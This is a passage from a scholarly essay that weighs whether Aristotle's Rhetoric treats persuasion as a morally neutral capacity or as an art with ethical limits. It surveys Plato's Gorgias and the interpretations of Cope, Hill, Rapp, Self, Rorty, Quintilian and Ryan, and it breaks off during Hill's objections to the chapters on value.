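# Is Aristotle's rhetoric a morally neutral capacity or an art with ethical limits?

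## Aristotle's Rhetoric and the passages that started the dispute

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* is a Greek treatise on persuasive public speaking from the fourth century BCE. Aristotle (384–322 BCE) spent twenty years in the Academy, Plato's school in Athens, and later opened his own school there. His account of rhetoric influenced the Roman manuals of Cicero and Quintilian, and teachers of writing and speech still use his categories. Aristotle describes rhetoric as an ability to find whatever might persuade, on either side of a case, but he also tells speakers not to persuade people of what is wrong. Scholars disagree about whether that instruction is part of the art itself or only advice to the people who practise it.

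### The treatise and its setting

The work has three books. Books I and II cover what a speaker can say to persuade an audience, and Book III covers style and the arrangement of a speech. Book III may originally have been a separate work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) notes that an ancient catalogue lists only two books on rhetoric, with two more on style. George Kennedy, who translated the treatise as Aristotle's *On Rhetoric* (2007), thinks Aristotle wrote it as a text for lectures to his own students. Kennedy also thinks Aristotle reused material from a course he had given to the general public some twenty years earlier and never revised the whole. A reader who finds two passages in conflict can therefore always reply that Aristotle wrote them at different times for different people.

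Aristotle discusses three kinds of speech. In the assembly, speakers urge or oppose a future course of action, and the issue is whether it will help or harm the city. In court, they accuse or defend someone over a past act, and the issue is justice. At ceremonies such as funerals, they praise or blame, and the audience has nothing to decide.

Most of the difficulty comes from rhetoric's use in the courts. Athens had no professional lawyers or public prosecutors, so citizens usually spoke for themselves, before juries of ordinary men that sometimes numbered a thousand or more. According to Dēmos, an online reference work on Athenian democracy, each side had a fixed amount of time, measured by a water-clock, and no trial lasted more than a day. Each litigant in turn told his story largely without interruption, pausing for a clerk to read out laws and evidence. The jurors then voted by secret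 ballot without discussing the case, and a tie acquitted the defendant. The jury therefore had to rely almost entirely on the two speeches.

In private suits, litigants swore to keep to the point at issue, according to *The Athenian Constitution*, which is attributed to Aristotle but may be by a pupil. Athenian law recognised "speaking outside the subject", or saying things that do not bear on the question to be judged, as a fault. It is less clear how far litigants respected the rule. Plato has Socrates say that other defendants parade their children before the jury but that he will not bring his three sons. In Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, an old juror describes with relish how a trembling father brings up his children to beg. The Center for Hellenic Studies' *Appeals to Pity and Displays of Anger* cautions that Plato disliked democracy and Aristophanes was writing comedy, and that the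 surviving speeches by professional writers handle pity in a controlled, almost formulaic way. Still, some amateurs almost certainly did make the kind of appeals that Plato and Aristophanes describe.

### Plato's challenge

Anyone who had to speak in such a court had reason to want lessons. Handbooks were on sale, and travelling teachers called sophists taught for a fee. Plato distrusted such teaching, and his fiercest attack on it is the *Gorgias*, a dialogue of about 380 BCE in which Socrates questions a famous Sicilian teacher of public speaking.

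Gorgias boasts in the dialogue that he has persuaded patients to take medicine or have surgery after his own brother, a doctor, had failed. He says that if a doctor and a trained speaker competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the speaker would win. He sees that this sounds alarming, and defends teachers of rhetoric by comparing them to boxing teachers. If a young man learns to box and then hits his father, Gorgias argues, nobody should hate the teacher or drive him out of the city, because he taught the skill for use against enemies and wrongdoers, and the pupil misused it.

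Socrates attacks this defence by getting Gorgias to agree that a pupil who arrives ignorant of justice will learn that from him too. Socrates then argues that, just as a man who has learned building is a builder, a man who has learned justice is just, and a just man never wants to do wrong. It would follow that no trained speaker could misuse rhetoric, but Gorgias has just said that some do. The argument is weak where it moves from knowing what is just to being just, and Kennedy reads it as ironic or deliberately provocative. Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, instead blames the first step, which he thinks Gorgias accepted only because he was ashamed to admit that he does not teach justice.

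Socrates then argues that rhetoric is a branch of flattery. He says that two genuine arts care for the body, gymnastics and medicine, and two corresponding arts care for the soul, legislation and justice. Each of these arts has a counterfeit. Cookery counterfeits medicine by serving what tastes good, and rhetoric counterfeits justice by telling juries and assemblies what they like to hear. In his example, a doctor competing with a cook before a jury of children would starve to death. He therefore calls rhetoric "the counterpart of cookery in the soul" (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925).

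Plato has Socrates give two reasons for this verdict. Flattery aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best, and its practitioners cannot explain why their methods work, so it is a knack and not an art. The Greek word for art, *techne*, means a teachable expertise whose practitioners understand why their methods succeed. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates also presses Gorgias to name the subject that rhetoricians know about, as doctors know about health, and none of the answers satisfies him.

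### Aristotle's opening line

The *Rhetoric* begins with the sentence "Rhetoric is the counterpart of Dialectic." Aristotle's word for "counterpart" is *antistrophos*, which Plato had used in the *Gorgias* to compare rhetoric with cookery. Kennedy and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both take the line as a reply to that dialogue. Students from the Academy would have recognized the allusion, and some may have thought it a joke.

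Dialectic is the practice of arguing for or against any thesis from *endoxa*, reputable opinions that most people or the wise accept. Aristotle's students did it as an exercise. One would put forward a claim, such as that pleasure is the only good, and another would try to trap him in a contradiction by asking yes-or-no questions. An orator also starts from what his audience already believes, but he gives a continuous speech and usually wants a verdict on a particular case, whereas the dialectician examines a general question.

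By pairing rhetoric with dialectic instead, Aristotle answers Plato's complaint that rhetoric has no subject matter of its own. Dialectic has none either, and no student of Plato would have dismissed it for that, because its method works on any subject. If rhetoric resembles dialectic, its lack of a special subject is not a defect. A few lines later, Aristotle answers the charge that rhetoric is a mere knack. He observes that everyone tries to accuse and defend, some at random and some from habit, and that some of them succeed. Because it is possible to investigate why they succeed, and such an investigation is the task of an art, rhetoric can be an art.

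The charge of flattery remains unanswered at this point. When Aristotle considers the worry that an unjust speaker could do great harm, he replies that the same is true of every good thing except virtue, and most of all of the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. Gorgias could have made the same argument about boxing. But Aristotle accompanies it with other claims that Gorgias does not make, and much of the dispute is about how much difference those claims make.

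### The definition and the comparison with medicine

Aristotle formally defines rhetoric at the start of the second chapter, at 1355b26. (Scholars cite Aristotle's works by the page, column and line of the 1831 Berlin edition.) In Kennedy's translation, rhetoric is "an ability, in each [particular] case, to see the available means of persuasion".

"Ability" here translates *dunamis*, a capacity to do or see something, which other translators render as "faculty" or "power". In this wording, Aristotle defines rhetoric by what it enables a person to see, rather than by the speeches it produces or its success in persuading people. Someone who has the art can use it to write a speech, judge someone else's, or work out how strong the other side's case is. Aristotle does not specify in the definition what the speaker is trying to achieve or whether the cause is good.

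Shortly before the definition, Aristotle compares rhetoric with medicine (1355b10–14) to explain why a speaker's skill should not be judged by whether he wins. He says that the function of rhetoric is to see the available means of persuasion in each case, and that it shares this feature with the other arts. A doctor's task is to bring the patient as far towards health as the case allows, and he can treat even a patient who will never recover well. Similarly, a speaker may do everything the art can do and still lose because the jurors are stubborn or have already taken sides. He has full command of the art if he overlooks nothing that might have persuaded them. Medicine aims at health, which is good for the patient, but Aristotle does not say here whether rhetoric has any comparable aim beyond persuasion.

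### The means of persuasion

The trained speaker looks for what Aristotle calls *pisteis* (singular *pistis*), a word that can mean proofs, means of persuasion or beliefs. Scholars dispute whether it implies that the resulting conviction is deserved. Some *pisteis* exist before the speaker starts work, such as witnesses, contracts and the testimony of slaves under torture, and he only has to use them. He must create others through the speech, and only these belong to the art. Scholars call them the technical *pisteis*, and there are three.

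A speaker persuades through character when the speech makes him seem trustworthy. Aristotle insists that this trust must come from the speech itself and not from the speaker's existing reputation. In Book II he says the audience must see practical intelligence, virtue and good will towards them in the speaker. A speaker who seemed to have practical intelligence and virtue but not good will might know the best course and keep it to himself.

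Persuasion through emotion works because people judge differently when they are friendly than when they are hostile. An angry juror sees an offence as grave, while a well-disposed one sees it as slight or as no offence at all.

Aristotle says that a speaker persuades through argument by proving something or seeming to prove it. The main instrument is the *enthymeme*, a deductive argument as used in public speech. It is usually short, because the audience cannot follow a long chain of reasoning, and it can leave out what everyone knows. To show that the athlete Dorieus has won a contest with a crown for its prize, it is enough to say that he won at Olympia, since the audience knows that the prize there is a crown. Most enthymemes have premises that hold only for the most part, since people debate about things that could turn out either way. Aristotle also gives a whole chapter to apparent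 enthymemes, which are fallacious arguments that an audience takes to be sound.

### What rhetoric is good for

Before defining rhetoric, Aristotle gives four reasons why it is useful (1355a20–b2). Kennedy thinks Aristotle was addressing philosophy students who had picked up Plato's contempt for the subject, since an ordinary Athenian would not have needed convincing.

1. What is true and just is by nature stronger than its opposite. If it loses in court, the people who argued for it are to blame, and rhetoric would have helped them.
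2. Some audiences cannot be taught, even by a speaker with the most exact knowledge. He has to argue from beliefs they already share.
3. A speaker should be able to argue persuasively on either side of a question, so as to see how matters really stand and to refute an opponent who argues unfairly. He should not actually do both, because one must not persuade people of what is wrong.
4. It would be absurd to be ashamed of failing to defend oneself with one's body and not ashamed of failing to do so with speech, which is more distinctive of human beings.

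All four describe a decent person using rhetoric for decent ends. But the skill in the third would serve a dishonest person equally well. Aristotle knows this, which is presumably why he puts the parenthesis about what is wrong there.

### The passages that pull apart

Most of the argument about the ethics of rhetoric depends on a few passages, several of them within two pages of one another.

- Aristotle defines rhetoric by what the speaker can see, with no mention of good or bad ends (1355b26).
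- He says that rhetoric and dialectic alone among the arts argue to opposite conclusions, and in the same breath that one must not persuade people of what is wrong (1355a29–36).
- He says that what makes someone a sophist is choice (*prohairesis*) and not capacity (1355b17–18).
- He compares moving a juror to anger, envy or pity to warping a ruler before using it (1354a24–26).
- He then counts emotion among the three technical *pisteis* (1356a14–17), and spends ten chapters of Book II on particular emotions and what provokes them.
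- He calls persuasion a sort of demonstration, on the ground that people are most convinced when they think something has been demonstrated (1355a4–6).
- He nonetheless allows for proving an "apparent truth" (1356a19–20), and in II.24 sets out ways of constructing fallacious arguments.
- He calls rhetoric an offshoot of dialectic and of the study of character, which he says deserves the name of politics (1356a25–27).
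- In I.9 he tells speakers how to praise someone, without raising any of the moral problems that might come up.

Scholars have interpreted this list in three ways. On the neutral reading, the art serves good and bad causes alike, and ethics enters only through the person who uses it. On the virtue reading, the art either belongs to practical wisdom (*phronesis*) or serves civic virtue. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to act, which Aristotle thinks is impossible without good character. On the proof reading, a speaker exercises the art only when he offers the audience proper grounds for conviction, whatever his cause.

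## The case that rhetoric is a neutral capacity

Forbes Hill (1981), in *The Amorality of Aristotle's Rhetoric*, says that most commentators hold the neutral reading. The Cambridge classicist Edward Cope, in *An Introduction to Aristotle's Rhetoric* (1867), wrote that rhetoric resembles dialectic in "being indifferent to the truth of its conclusions", but only so far as we consider rhetoric as an art and the speaker as an artist. An orator may care a great deal which side wins, but he is good at the art if he argues well by its rules, whichever side he is on. A scientific proof, by contrast, aims to reach the truth. Cope's claim is only about what expertise in rhetoric consists in. He had no sympathy for unscrupulous speakers and thought the sophists' teaching deserved the contempt that Plato and Aristotle had for it.

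Kennedy held the same view for over forty years. Hill quotes Kennedy's statement, in his 1963 history of Greek persuasion, that Aristotle considered "the art itself" amoral. In the preface to his translation of Aristotle, Kennedy says that Aristotle was perhaps the first to see clearly that people could use the art for good or ill. He also calls Aristotle's attitude to rhetoric ambivalent, since Aristotle wanted his students both to understand the dangers that Plato had dramatised and to hold their own in public life.

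Aristotle calls rhetoric a *dunamis*, or capacity, which means that it is an ability, but a defender of the neutral reading needs other evidence to show that the ability is neutral. Alexander of Aphrodisias, an ancient commentator on Aristotle, thought that Aristotle called dialectic and rhetoric capacities because both can reach either of two opposite conclusions. Cope rejects this explanation. Aristotle uses the same word for politics and generalship, and a statesman or a general is not indifferent between opposite conclusions. When Aristotle specifies what dialectic and rhetoric are capacities for, he says that they are for supplying arguments.

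### Hill's argument

Hill presents that evidence most fully. He was answering two scholars, Eugene Ryan and Lois Self, who had found moral commitments in the treatise, but his case for neutrality, summarized below, is separate from his criticisms of them.

1. Aristotle calls rhetoric the counterpart of dialectic. As far as Hill knows, nobody has ever claimed that the *Topics*, Aristotle's treatise on dialectic, is a morally committed work. Anyone who makes that claim about the *Rhetoric* ought to be able to make it about the *Topics* too.
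2. Neither art has a subject matter of its own. Rhetoric therefore has no moral content, just as it has no medical content.
3. Both are, in Hill's translation of 1356a33, "capacities for generating arguments". They produce arguments for a person to examine, including some that only look good.
4. These arguments lead to opposite conclusions. In I.7, for example, Aristotle says that a rare thing is a greater good than a plentiful one, as gold is than iron, because it is harder to get. He then says that one can also argue the reverse, because people can make use of a plentiful thing more often. He does not tell the speaker which is right.
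5. The instruction not to persuade people of what is wrong comes just after Aristotle has said that the speaker should examine both sides. Hill takes it to be about what to do with the arguments afterwards. A speaker has to have found them all before he can judge that some would lead to bad ends, and Aristotle puts sophistry down to the speaker's choice and not to the capacity.
6. An art with no subject and no commitments of its own is a tool, and people who know about other things must decide how to use it. Aristotle accepts this status for rhetoric.

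The comparison with the *Topics* is suggestive, but it is an argument from analogy. A trial that goes badly may end in an innocent person's death, while a dialectical exercise that goes badly ends with a student contradicting himself. Aristotle could therefore have had reasons for putting limits on public speakers that did not apply to students, even though he calls the two arts counterparts.

An art can also have standards without having a subject matter of its own. Dialectic has no subject of its own, but a dialectician still has to know why some arguments are valid and others are not. He can defend any thesis, but he must follow strict rules in defending it. Hill's first four steps give good grounds for thinking that the art of rhetoric is neutral about conclusions, but much weaker grounds for thinking that it is neutral about methods.

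### An art that takes orders

The sixth step is the most original. Hill reads the opening chapters of the *Rhetoric* as a series of answers to the *Gorgias*. He thinks Gorgias gets into trouble in that dialogue because neither answer he could give about his responsibility suits him.

Gorgias could say, as most sophists did, that he teaches his pupils to be good. But Socrates would ask him what virtue is and how he knows he is teaching it, and Gorgias, who had a reputation for doubting that people can know things, has good reason to avoid those questions. Or he could keep his comparison with boxing. The trouble, according to Hill, is that boxing is a humble skill, and nobody thinks boxers should decide when the city fights. If rhetoric is like boxing, experts in something more important should govern its use, and Gorgias believes that nothing is more important. Rachel Barney, in *Gorgias'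 Defense* (2010), points out that he has just boasted that a trained speaker can make slaves of the doctor and the physical trainer.

Aristotle can accept that rhetoric has a humble status. Cope points to a passage near the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* where Aristotle says that even the most honoured capacities, such as generalship, household management and rhetoric, fall under politics. Politics directs them as an architect directs builders. A general can know how to win a battle without knowing whether the city should go to war. On the neutral reading, a speaker likewise knows how to make the best case for an alliance but needs political and ethical knowledge to judge whether the alliance is a good idea.

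Hill adds that Aristotle's students could study ethics and politics in other courses, so the course on rhetoric did not have to make them good. Many sophists taught little except rhetoric, so admitting that it was only a tool would have meant admitting that their schools left out the most important things. Aristotle also did not think that a work needed moral content to be serious. He wrote the *Categories*, the *Topics* and the *Prior Analytics* about method, and later readers called his logical works the *Organon*, which means "tool".

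A critic could argue that if rhetoric falls under politics, and politics aims at the human good, rhetoric may take on that aim as well. The comparison with generalship counts against this, since a general who wins an unjust war is still good at being a general. Aristotle also seems anxious to distinguish the two arts when he remarks at 1356a27–30 that rhetoric dresses itself up as politics, partly because its teachers are ignorant or are frauds.

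### Internal and external ends

Some readers find it hard to believe that Aristotle, a philosopher of the virtues, would have taught a technique with no moral aim. Christof Rapp, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the *Rhetoric*, considers this worry legitimate and answers it by separating two kinds of end. The *internal* end of rhetoric is its defining function, which is to consider what is persuasive. Since there may be something persuasive on both sides of a question, the art is neutral between true and false and between just and unjust. The *external* ends are the purposes rhetoric is useful for, and these can be admirable. Rapp's examples include defending an innocent person, talking the assembly out of a harmful decision and standing up to demagogues.

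This makes sense of the first two chapters, where Aristotle lists the decent uses of rhetoric and then leaves them out of the definition. On Rapp's account, Aristotle is answering two different questions. Rapp also readily accepts that people can misuse Aristotle's rhetoric, and notes that Aristotle himself describes in the *Politics* how demagogues overthrew democracies.

Rapp acknowledges that the distinction between internal and external ends is his own and not Aristotle's, though Aristotle draws a similar one between a thing's function and what it is useful for. Someone who thinks that the art has an ethical limit can accept the distinction and disagree about where the limit goes. The function of medicine, for instance, already includes a good for the patient, so an art's internal end need not be neutral. The case for neutrality here rests on the wording of the definition, where Aristotle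 mentions only persuasion. Rapp is not fully a neutralist, since he thinks that the art also requires speakers to help the jury reach a real judgement.

### The reply to the charge of misuse

Aristotle's discussion of misuse at 1355b2–7 seems at first to state the neutral reading. He grants that an unjust speaker could do great harm with rhetoric, but replies, in Barney's translation, that "it has this in common with all good things except virtue". He adds that the things that do the most harm when used unjustly, such as strength and health, also do the most good when used justly.

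Barney shows that writers used this argument for centuries. Isocrates, who ran a famous school of rhetoric in Athens, used it before Aristotle did. He wrote that if critics object to public speaking because some speakers lie, they should also object to wealth, strength and courage. Centuries later, Quintilian suggested that by the critics' reasoning we should give up eating, because food often makes us ill, and never go indoors, because houses sometimes fall down. The important difference between Isocrates' version and Aristotle's is that Isocrates includes courage, a virtue, among the things that people misuse, whereas Aristotle says that virtue is the one exception.

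Barney reconstructs the objection Aristotle is answering as a short argument: anything people can use to do harm is bad, people can use rhetoric to do harm, and therefore rhetoric is bad. Aristotle's examples refute the first premise, since it would make health bad. He can then hold that rhetoric has what Barney calls presumptive goodness, meaning that it is good by its own nature and normally has good effects, even though people sometimes abuse it.

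Aristotle calls health and wealth goods and groups rhetoric with them. He is therefore claiming that rhetoric is worth having, which is not quite the same as claiming that it is neutral. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, by contrast, Socrates does treat health and wealth as neutral, arguing that they are in themselves neither good nor bad, because foolish people come to harm through them, and that only wisdom is good.

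The neutral reading is defensible if it means that rhetoric, like strength, is good to have but can be used well or badly. A strong man can lift a beam off a neighbour or break the neighbour's arm. Aristotle's exception for virtue supports this reading, because nobody can use justice unjustly. If mastering rhetoric involved becoming just, Aristotle could have answered the objection about misuse much more quickly by saying that no one who has the art would ever use it to do wrong, as Socrates had manoeuvred Gorgias into saying. Aristotle instead concedes that an unjust person can have the art and do great damage with it, which is hard to reconcile with any view that makes virtue part of the art.

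The passage says much less about methods. Quintilian mentions doctors who were caught using poison. Medicine aims at health and has strict standards of practice, but a murderer can still use what he learned as a doctor. Similarly, a man could ruin a harmless rival out of spite by prosecuting him for a trivial offence with sound evidence. He would be using rhetoric unjustly even if the art consisted only of sound argument. So the fact that people can misuse rhetoric does not show that the art includes every effective way of persuading people.

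I also doubt that Plato would have been impressed. His complaint in the *Gorgias* is about what rhetoric is, and Barney argues that Aristotle and Isocrates answer him as though he had only complained that some speakers behave badly. If rhetoric is by nature a fraud, comparing it with health begs the question. To answer Plato, Aristotle needs his separate claim that truth and justice are naturally stronger than their opposites, so that having more skilled speakers will tend to lead to more correct decisions. Cope accepts this claim and still calls the art indifferent to truth. I think he can consistently hold both views, because the speaker with the worse case has the same art as his opponent, even though his job is harder.

 

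### Devices that work but do not belong to the art

Aristotle's attack on the handbook writers is the main difficulty for the neutral reading. He complains that they neglect proof and concentrate on slander, pity and anger, which he considers outside the subject. But if rhetoric is the art of seeing whatever might persuade, and weeping children would persuade a jury, then a speaker who overlooks the children has missed an available means of persuasion. A purely neutral expert has no evident reason to leave them out.

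Such devices worked. Cope quotes Quintilian's story of the Roman orator Antonius, who defended Manius Aquilius by tearing open his client's clothes to show his scars from fighting for his country. People believed the sight of them did more than anything else to win the acquittal.

Defenders of the neutral reading can answer that Aristotle leaves these devices out because they are unmethodical, not because they are immoral. The means of persuasion that belong to the art must come from the speech itself, and the speaker must find them by working out what is persuasive in the case and why. The scars that Antonius uncovered on Aquilius came from battle, not from the speech. Cope accordingly separates a "scientific" way of arousing emotion, through the speech, from an unscientific one that relies on things brought in from outside. Similarly, the author of a chess manual can leave out distracting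 an opponent by coughing without having any moral view about it.

This works well for scars and children, but less well for slander. Slander is part of the speech itself, and anyone can study which slanders succeed and why. Aristotle himself lists ways of creating and dispelling prejudice against an opponent in III.15. In his opening lines, he says that an art exists where someone can investigate the reasons for success. By that test, there could be a methodical art of irrelevant abuse. The problem with slander must therefore be its irrelevance, and lack of method does not explain why irrelevance should matter.

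A defender of the neutral reading could appeal to rhetoric's link with dialectic and say that rhetoric deals in arguments, so anything that does not bear on the question belongs to a different activity. This reply does not rely on morality, but it narrows the definition from the available means of persuasion to the available means that bear on the point at issue, and Aristotle would need a reason for narrowing it there. Rapp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leaves open whether that reason lies in the requirements of method alone or in the kind of judgement a speaker ought to produce in his hearers. If it lies in the judgement, a speaker can still use the art for either side, but not by every means that would win.

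## The case that rhetoric belongs to practical wisdom

Aristotle calls rhetoric an offshoot of dialectic and also of the study of character (1356a25–27). Hill bases his case for neutrality on the link with dialectic. Scholars who connect the art with virtue put more weight on the link with character. Three of them make quite different claims, and a reader could accept any one and reject the other two. Lois Self (1979), in *Rhetoric and Phronesis*, holds that the person of practical wisdom would use the art best. Ryan (1972), in *Aristotle's Rhetoric and Ethics and the Ethos of Society*, argues that several chapters of the treatise set out Aristotle's own views about what is good. Garver (1993), in *Deception in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that the art has its own standards, which a speaker can fail to meet even when he wins.

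### The person who would use the art best

Self starts from the fact that rhetoric and practical wisdom deal with the same subjects. People deliberate only about things that could turn out in more than one way, and they make speeches about the same things. Both abilities lead to decisions, and both involve desire and emotion as well as reasoning. Aristotle also includes practical wisdom in his list of virtues in *Rhetoric* I.9, and in II.1 he names it first among the three qualities an audience must see in a speaker.

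In *Was Aristotle a Virtue Argumentation Theorist?*, Aberdein quotes Self's conclusion that the person of practical wisdom "has both the capacity and incentive to be an ideal practitioner" of Aristotle's art. For example, someone who sees that a proposed war would be a disaster has a strong incentive to learn how to talk the assembly out of it.

Hill replies that two abilities can deal with the same matters without being the same. (Auditing and embezzlement both deal with a company's accounts.) He says practical wisdom is a settled disposition to choose well, while rhetoric is a collection of methods and materials for arguing about what to choose. The list of virtues in I.9 doesn't support Self's view either. It shows that a speaker can praise someone for being wise, but speakers can also praise people for being brave, and nobody infers from this that courage is part of the art.

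Hill's best point concerns II.1, where Aristotle says only that the speaker must *appear* wise. The audience knows that people often give bad advice because they are foolish, so speakers assure it that they have thought about the matter for a long time. A speaker who left this out would neglect an available means of persuasion, whether or not the assurance was true.

*Phronesis* in II.1 may not even have the meaning Self needs. Aberdein reports William Fortenbaugh's suggestion that the word there means good sense in the everyday way, not practical wisdom in the technical sense of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. That would explain why Aristotle thinks a speaker could have *phronesis* and virtue and still withhold his best advice out of ill will. A person with practical wisdom in the full sense would not normally do that.

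Self's defenders can answer that wisdom is harder to fake than Hill suggests. Because the audience's trust has to come from the speech itself, a speaker must give advice that looks sensible to people who will live with the results, while an opponent tries to make it look silly. In I.4 Aristotle says that political speakers need to know about revenue, war and peace, defence, trade and legislation. A fool would soon fail, but a shrewd and well-informed scoundrel might not. The reply shows that a speaker needs knowledge and cleverness, but Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from wisdom.

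Hill concedes to Self that Aristotle probably designed the course for people of practical wisdom, namely graduates of his own school who had studied ethics and logic and now had to speak in public. In Hill's words, Aristotle wrote for "the intellectual descendants of Pericles, not of Cleon". Pericles was the great Athenian statesman, and Cleon was the most notorious of the demagogues who came after him. Hill and Self therefore largely agree about who ought to use the art, but disagree about whether we can infer anything about the art from this.

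Practical wisdom might also lie in the debate as a whole. According to Aberdein, Arash Abizadeh (2002) thinks that ethical rhetoric needs wisdom in the audience as well as in the speaker. Allard-Nelson (2001), in *Virtue in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, holds nearly the opposite, that rhetoric depends on an audience of ordinary people, because a speaker could only persuade a wise listener to do what she would have done anyway. Aberdein thinks Abizadeh's own account can settle the disagreement. Abizadeh holds that the art's structure tends to produce the judgements a wise person would reach, even in a city whose citizens have ethical shortcomings. The audience would then be wise as a group, though its individual members are not.

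This fits Aristotle's remark in the *Politics* that ordinary people, when they meet together, judge better than experts or at least no worse. It also depends on conditions that no single speaker controls, such as a capable speaker on the other side. And it puts no obligation on anyone, since a speaker who argues a bad case skilfully contributes to the collective process as much as his opponent does.

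### Why the wise person needs rhetoric

Rorty (2011), in *Aristotle on the Virtues of Rhetoric*, takes the middle view that the wise person must be good at rhetoric but that rhetorical skill alone does not make anyone wise.

Rorty's argument relies on Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle divides practical wisdom into several abilities. One of these is understanding (*sunesis*), the ability to grasp the point of something and judge it correctly. Practical wisdom directs action, but understanding only produces a judgement, and a bad person can have it. Rorty's example is a vicious general who correctly judges that a military strategy will work. Persuading an audience draws on understanding, cleverness and similar abilities, so a speaker with terrible aims, such as Cleon, one of her examples, can be brilliant at it.

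Practical wisdom in turn depends on rhetoric, because for Aristotle acting virtuously includes getting the moment, the manner and the motive right, and in public life the right act is very often a speech. The wise person needs to know only enough about medicine and building to judge their place in the city and what the city should spend on them. But if he cannot speak well when the assembly is deciding, Rorty says, "his intelligence is sterile".

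This argument is most convincing for people in politics, and harder to apply to a wise farmer who avoids the assembly. Rorty suggests that finding the right words and comparisons matters in private deliberation too, though she admits that Aristotle left no full account of how language relates to thought.

Hill could accept nearly everything in Rorty's view, because Rorty says that a speaker does not know what is best merely by having the craft. She also thinks a wise speaker will sometimes choose not to give the most rigorous or the most truthful argument. On her account, practical wisdom governs the speaker's aims and when he should use each argument, but it does not confine him to sound arguments.

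### Quintilian's good man

Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century CE, defined the orator as "a good man skilled in speaking", a phrase he took from the elder Cato. He explicitly claimed that nobody could become an orator without being good, not just that orators ought to be good.

Some of his reasons are psychological. Learning to speak well takes years of concentrated study, for example, and he thought a mind full of greed and scheming could not manage it. He foresaw that critics would cite a wicked man of supreme eloquence, and replied that even if such a man existed, he would refuse to call him an orator. This reply only restricts the use of the word "orator", since such a man could still persuade an assembly to vote for a ruinous expedition.

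Aristotle could have done the same, and it would have given him a quick reply to Plato. One reason he did not is that, as Hill points out, he wrote only about a method, whereas Quintilian wrote about the complete education of an orator.

A deeper reason lies in how Aristotle separates art from practical wisdom. Garver points to *Nicomachean Ethics* 1140b21–24, where Aristotle says that deliberate mistakes are less bad than accidental ones in an art, but worse in practical wisdom. A flute player who plays a wrong note on purpose, perhaps to show a pupil what it sounds like, is no worse a flute player for it, but someone who makes a bad choice on purpose shows a lack of practical wisdom. Like the flute player, a speaker who loses a case on purpose because he has found out that his client is guilty is still as skilled as before. If rhetoric is an art, as Aristotle argues from the first page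 of the *Rhetoric*, it cannot also be practical wisdom.

Quintilian's definition also restrains speakers less than one might expect. It requires the speaker to be good, which limits the causes he will take up but leaves open how he may argue for them. Quintilian allowed a good man to mislead a court for a good enough reason, such as saving someone who really had plotted against a tyrant.

### Ryan on rhetoric and the values of a society

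Ryan's argument begins with Aristotle's rejection of Plato's Forms. Plato had grounded ethics in these perfect, unchanging standards of goodness and justice, which exist apart from the world we see. Without them, Aristotle needed something else for a philosopher of ethics to study. According to Ryan, he chose the *ethos* of a society, meaning its settled way of judging situations and making choices. This is why Aristotle insists in the *Ethics* that students arrive with a good upbringing. The course will clarify the values they already have but will not change them much.

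Ryan thinks Aristotle wrote the *Rhetoric* largely to explain where a society's ethos comes from. Speakers in the assembly persuade people that some things are useful and others harmful, and speakers at ceremonies persuade them that some people deserve praise. Parents and friends do the same on a smaller scale when they give advice. Over time, people get used to valuing certain things, and the society acquires proverbs, common opinions and unwritten laws.

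Ryan argues that this account does not reduce morality to whatever speakers persuade people to accept, because Aristotle claims that people have a natural aptitude for the truth and usually reach it (1355a15–17). Ryan takes Aristotle to mean that when most people agree that something is good, they agree because it is good, and their agreement does not make it so. Aristotle blames demagogues and tyrants when societies go wrong.

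Ryan thinks that if rhetoric has this much influence on a society's values, Aristotle must have been serious about the chapters on value. These are I.5 on happiness, I.6 on what is good, I.7 on which goods are greater, and I.9 on virtue and the noble. Ryan calls most of this material "substantive", meaning that it is Aristotle's own doctrine. He sets aside some "technical" passages, such as the advice in I.7 that a thing looks bigger if the speaker goes through its parts one by one.

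Ryan then says that the substantive material is not part of the art. In his view, Aristotle introduces it "for the sake of example" (1360b7) to help speakers use the art, whose only test for a means of persuasion is whether it is apt to persuade. So Ryan finds moral commitments in Aristotle's book, but he agrees with Cope about the nature of the art.

### Hill's objections to the chapters on value

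Hill denies that the book contains such commitments even in the chapters where Ryan finds them. How far the ethics of the *Rhetoric* matches that of the ethical treatises has remained a live question. Rorty's collection *Essays on Aristotle's Rhetoric* (1996) includes T. H. Irwin's "Ethics in the Rhetoric and in the Ethics" and Troels Engberg-Pedersen's "Is There an Ethical Dimension to Aristotelian Rhetoric?" Hill's case rests on particular passages, beginning with I.5, where Aristotle offers four definitions of happiness in a row (1360b14–17):

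1. right action together with virtue
2. a self-sufficient life
3. the most pleasant life that is also secure
4. a flourishing condition of property and persons, with the power to protect and use them

The first definition is close to the one in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and the second is at least compatible with it. The third would suit a careful hedonist, and Hill says many sophists could have offered the fourth. Aristotle goes on to work out the parts of happiness from all four, without showing a preference. Health is a part of happiness, for example, because it keeps other goods safe and people need it to get the most pleasure. Hill concludes that Aristotle is collecting the views of rival schools and treating them as equally probable for making speeches.

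Ryan has a good answer to a related complaint, that Aristotle's twelve parts of happiness include things like being tall and good at athletics. He takes Aristotle to mean that someone with all twelve would certainly be happy, not that a short person can't be. This does not explain the four definitions, but Ryan's account of Aristotle's method suggests a reply. In the *Ethics*, too, Aristotle often starts by setting out what people commonly say, so he can list rival opinions and still be serious. But in the *Ethics* he then works through the conflicts between those opinions and tries to show which survive. In *Rhetoric* I.5 he stops before that stage, as a speaker would want.

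Aristotle's contrary rules about rare and abundant things in I.7 fall within the part that Ryan calls substantive. Ryan's side can say that both rules are true if other things are equal. Being hard to get counts in favour of gold, being useful counts in favour of iron, and a sensible person weighs the two. That seems a fair description of how people deliberate.

Hill's other examples from the chapter are more awkward. Aristotle says that if the biggest man is bigger than the biggest woman, then men in general are bigger than women, and the other way round (1363b21–27). Hill thinks generalizations of this kind are false almost as often as they are true. Aristotle also mentions an argument that justice has little value because seeming just is better than being just, which is not true of health (1365b5–8). Hill admits that Aristotle only reports this argument, but in a treatise on value one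 would expect an explanation of what is wrong with it.

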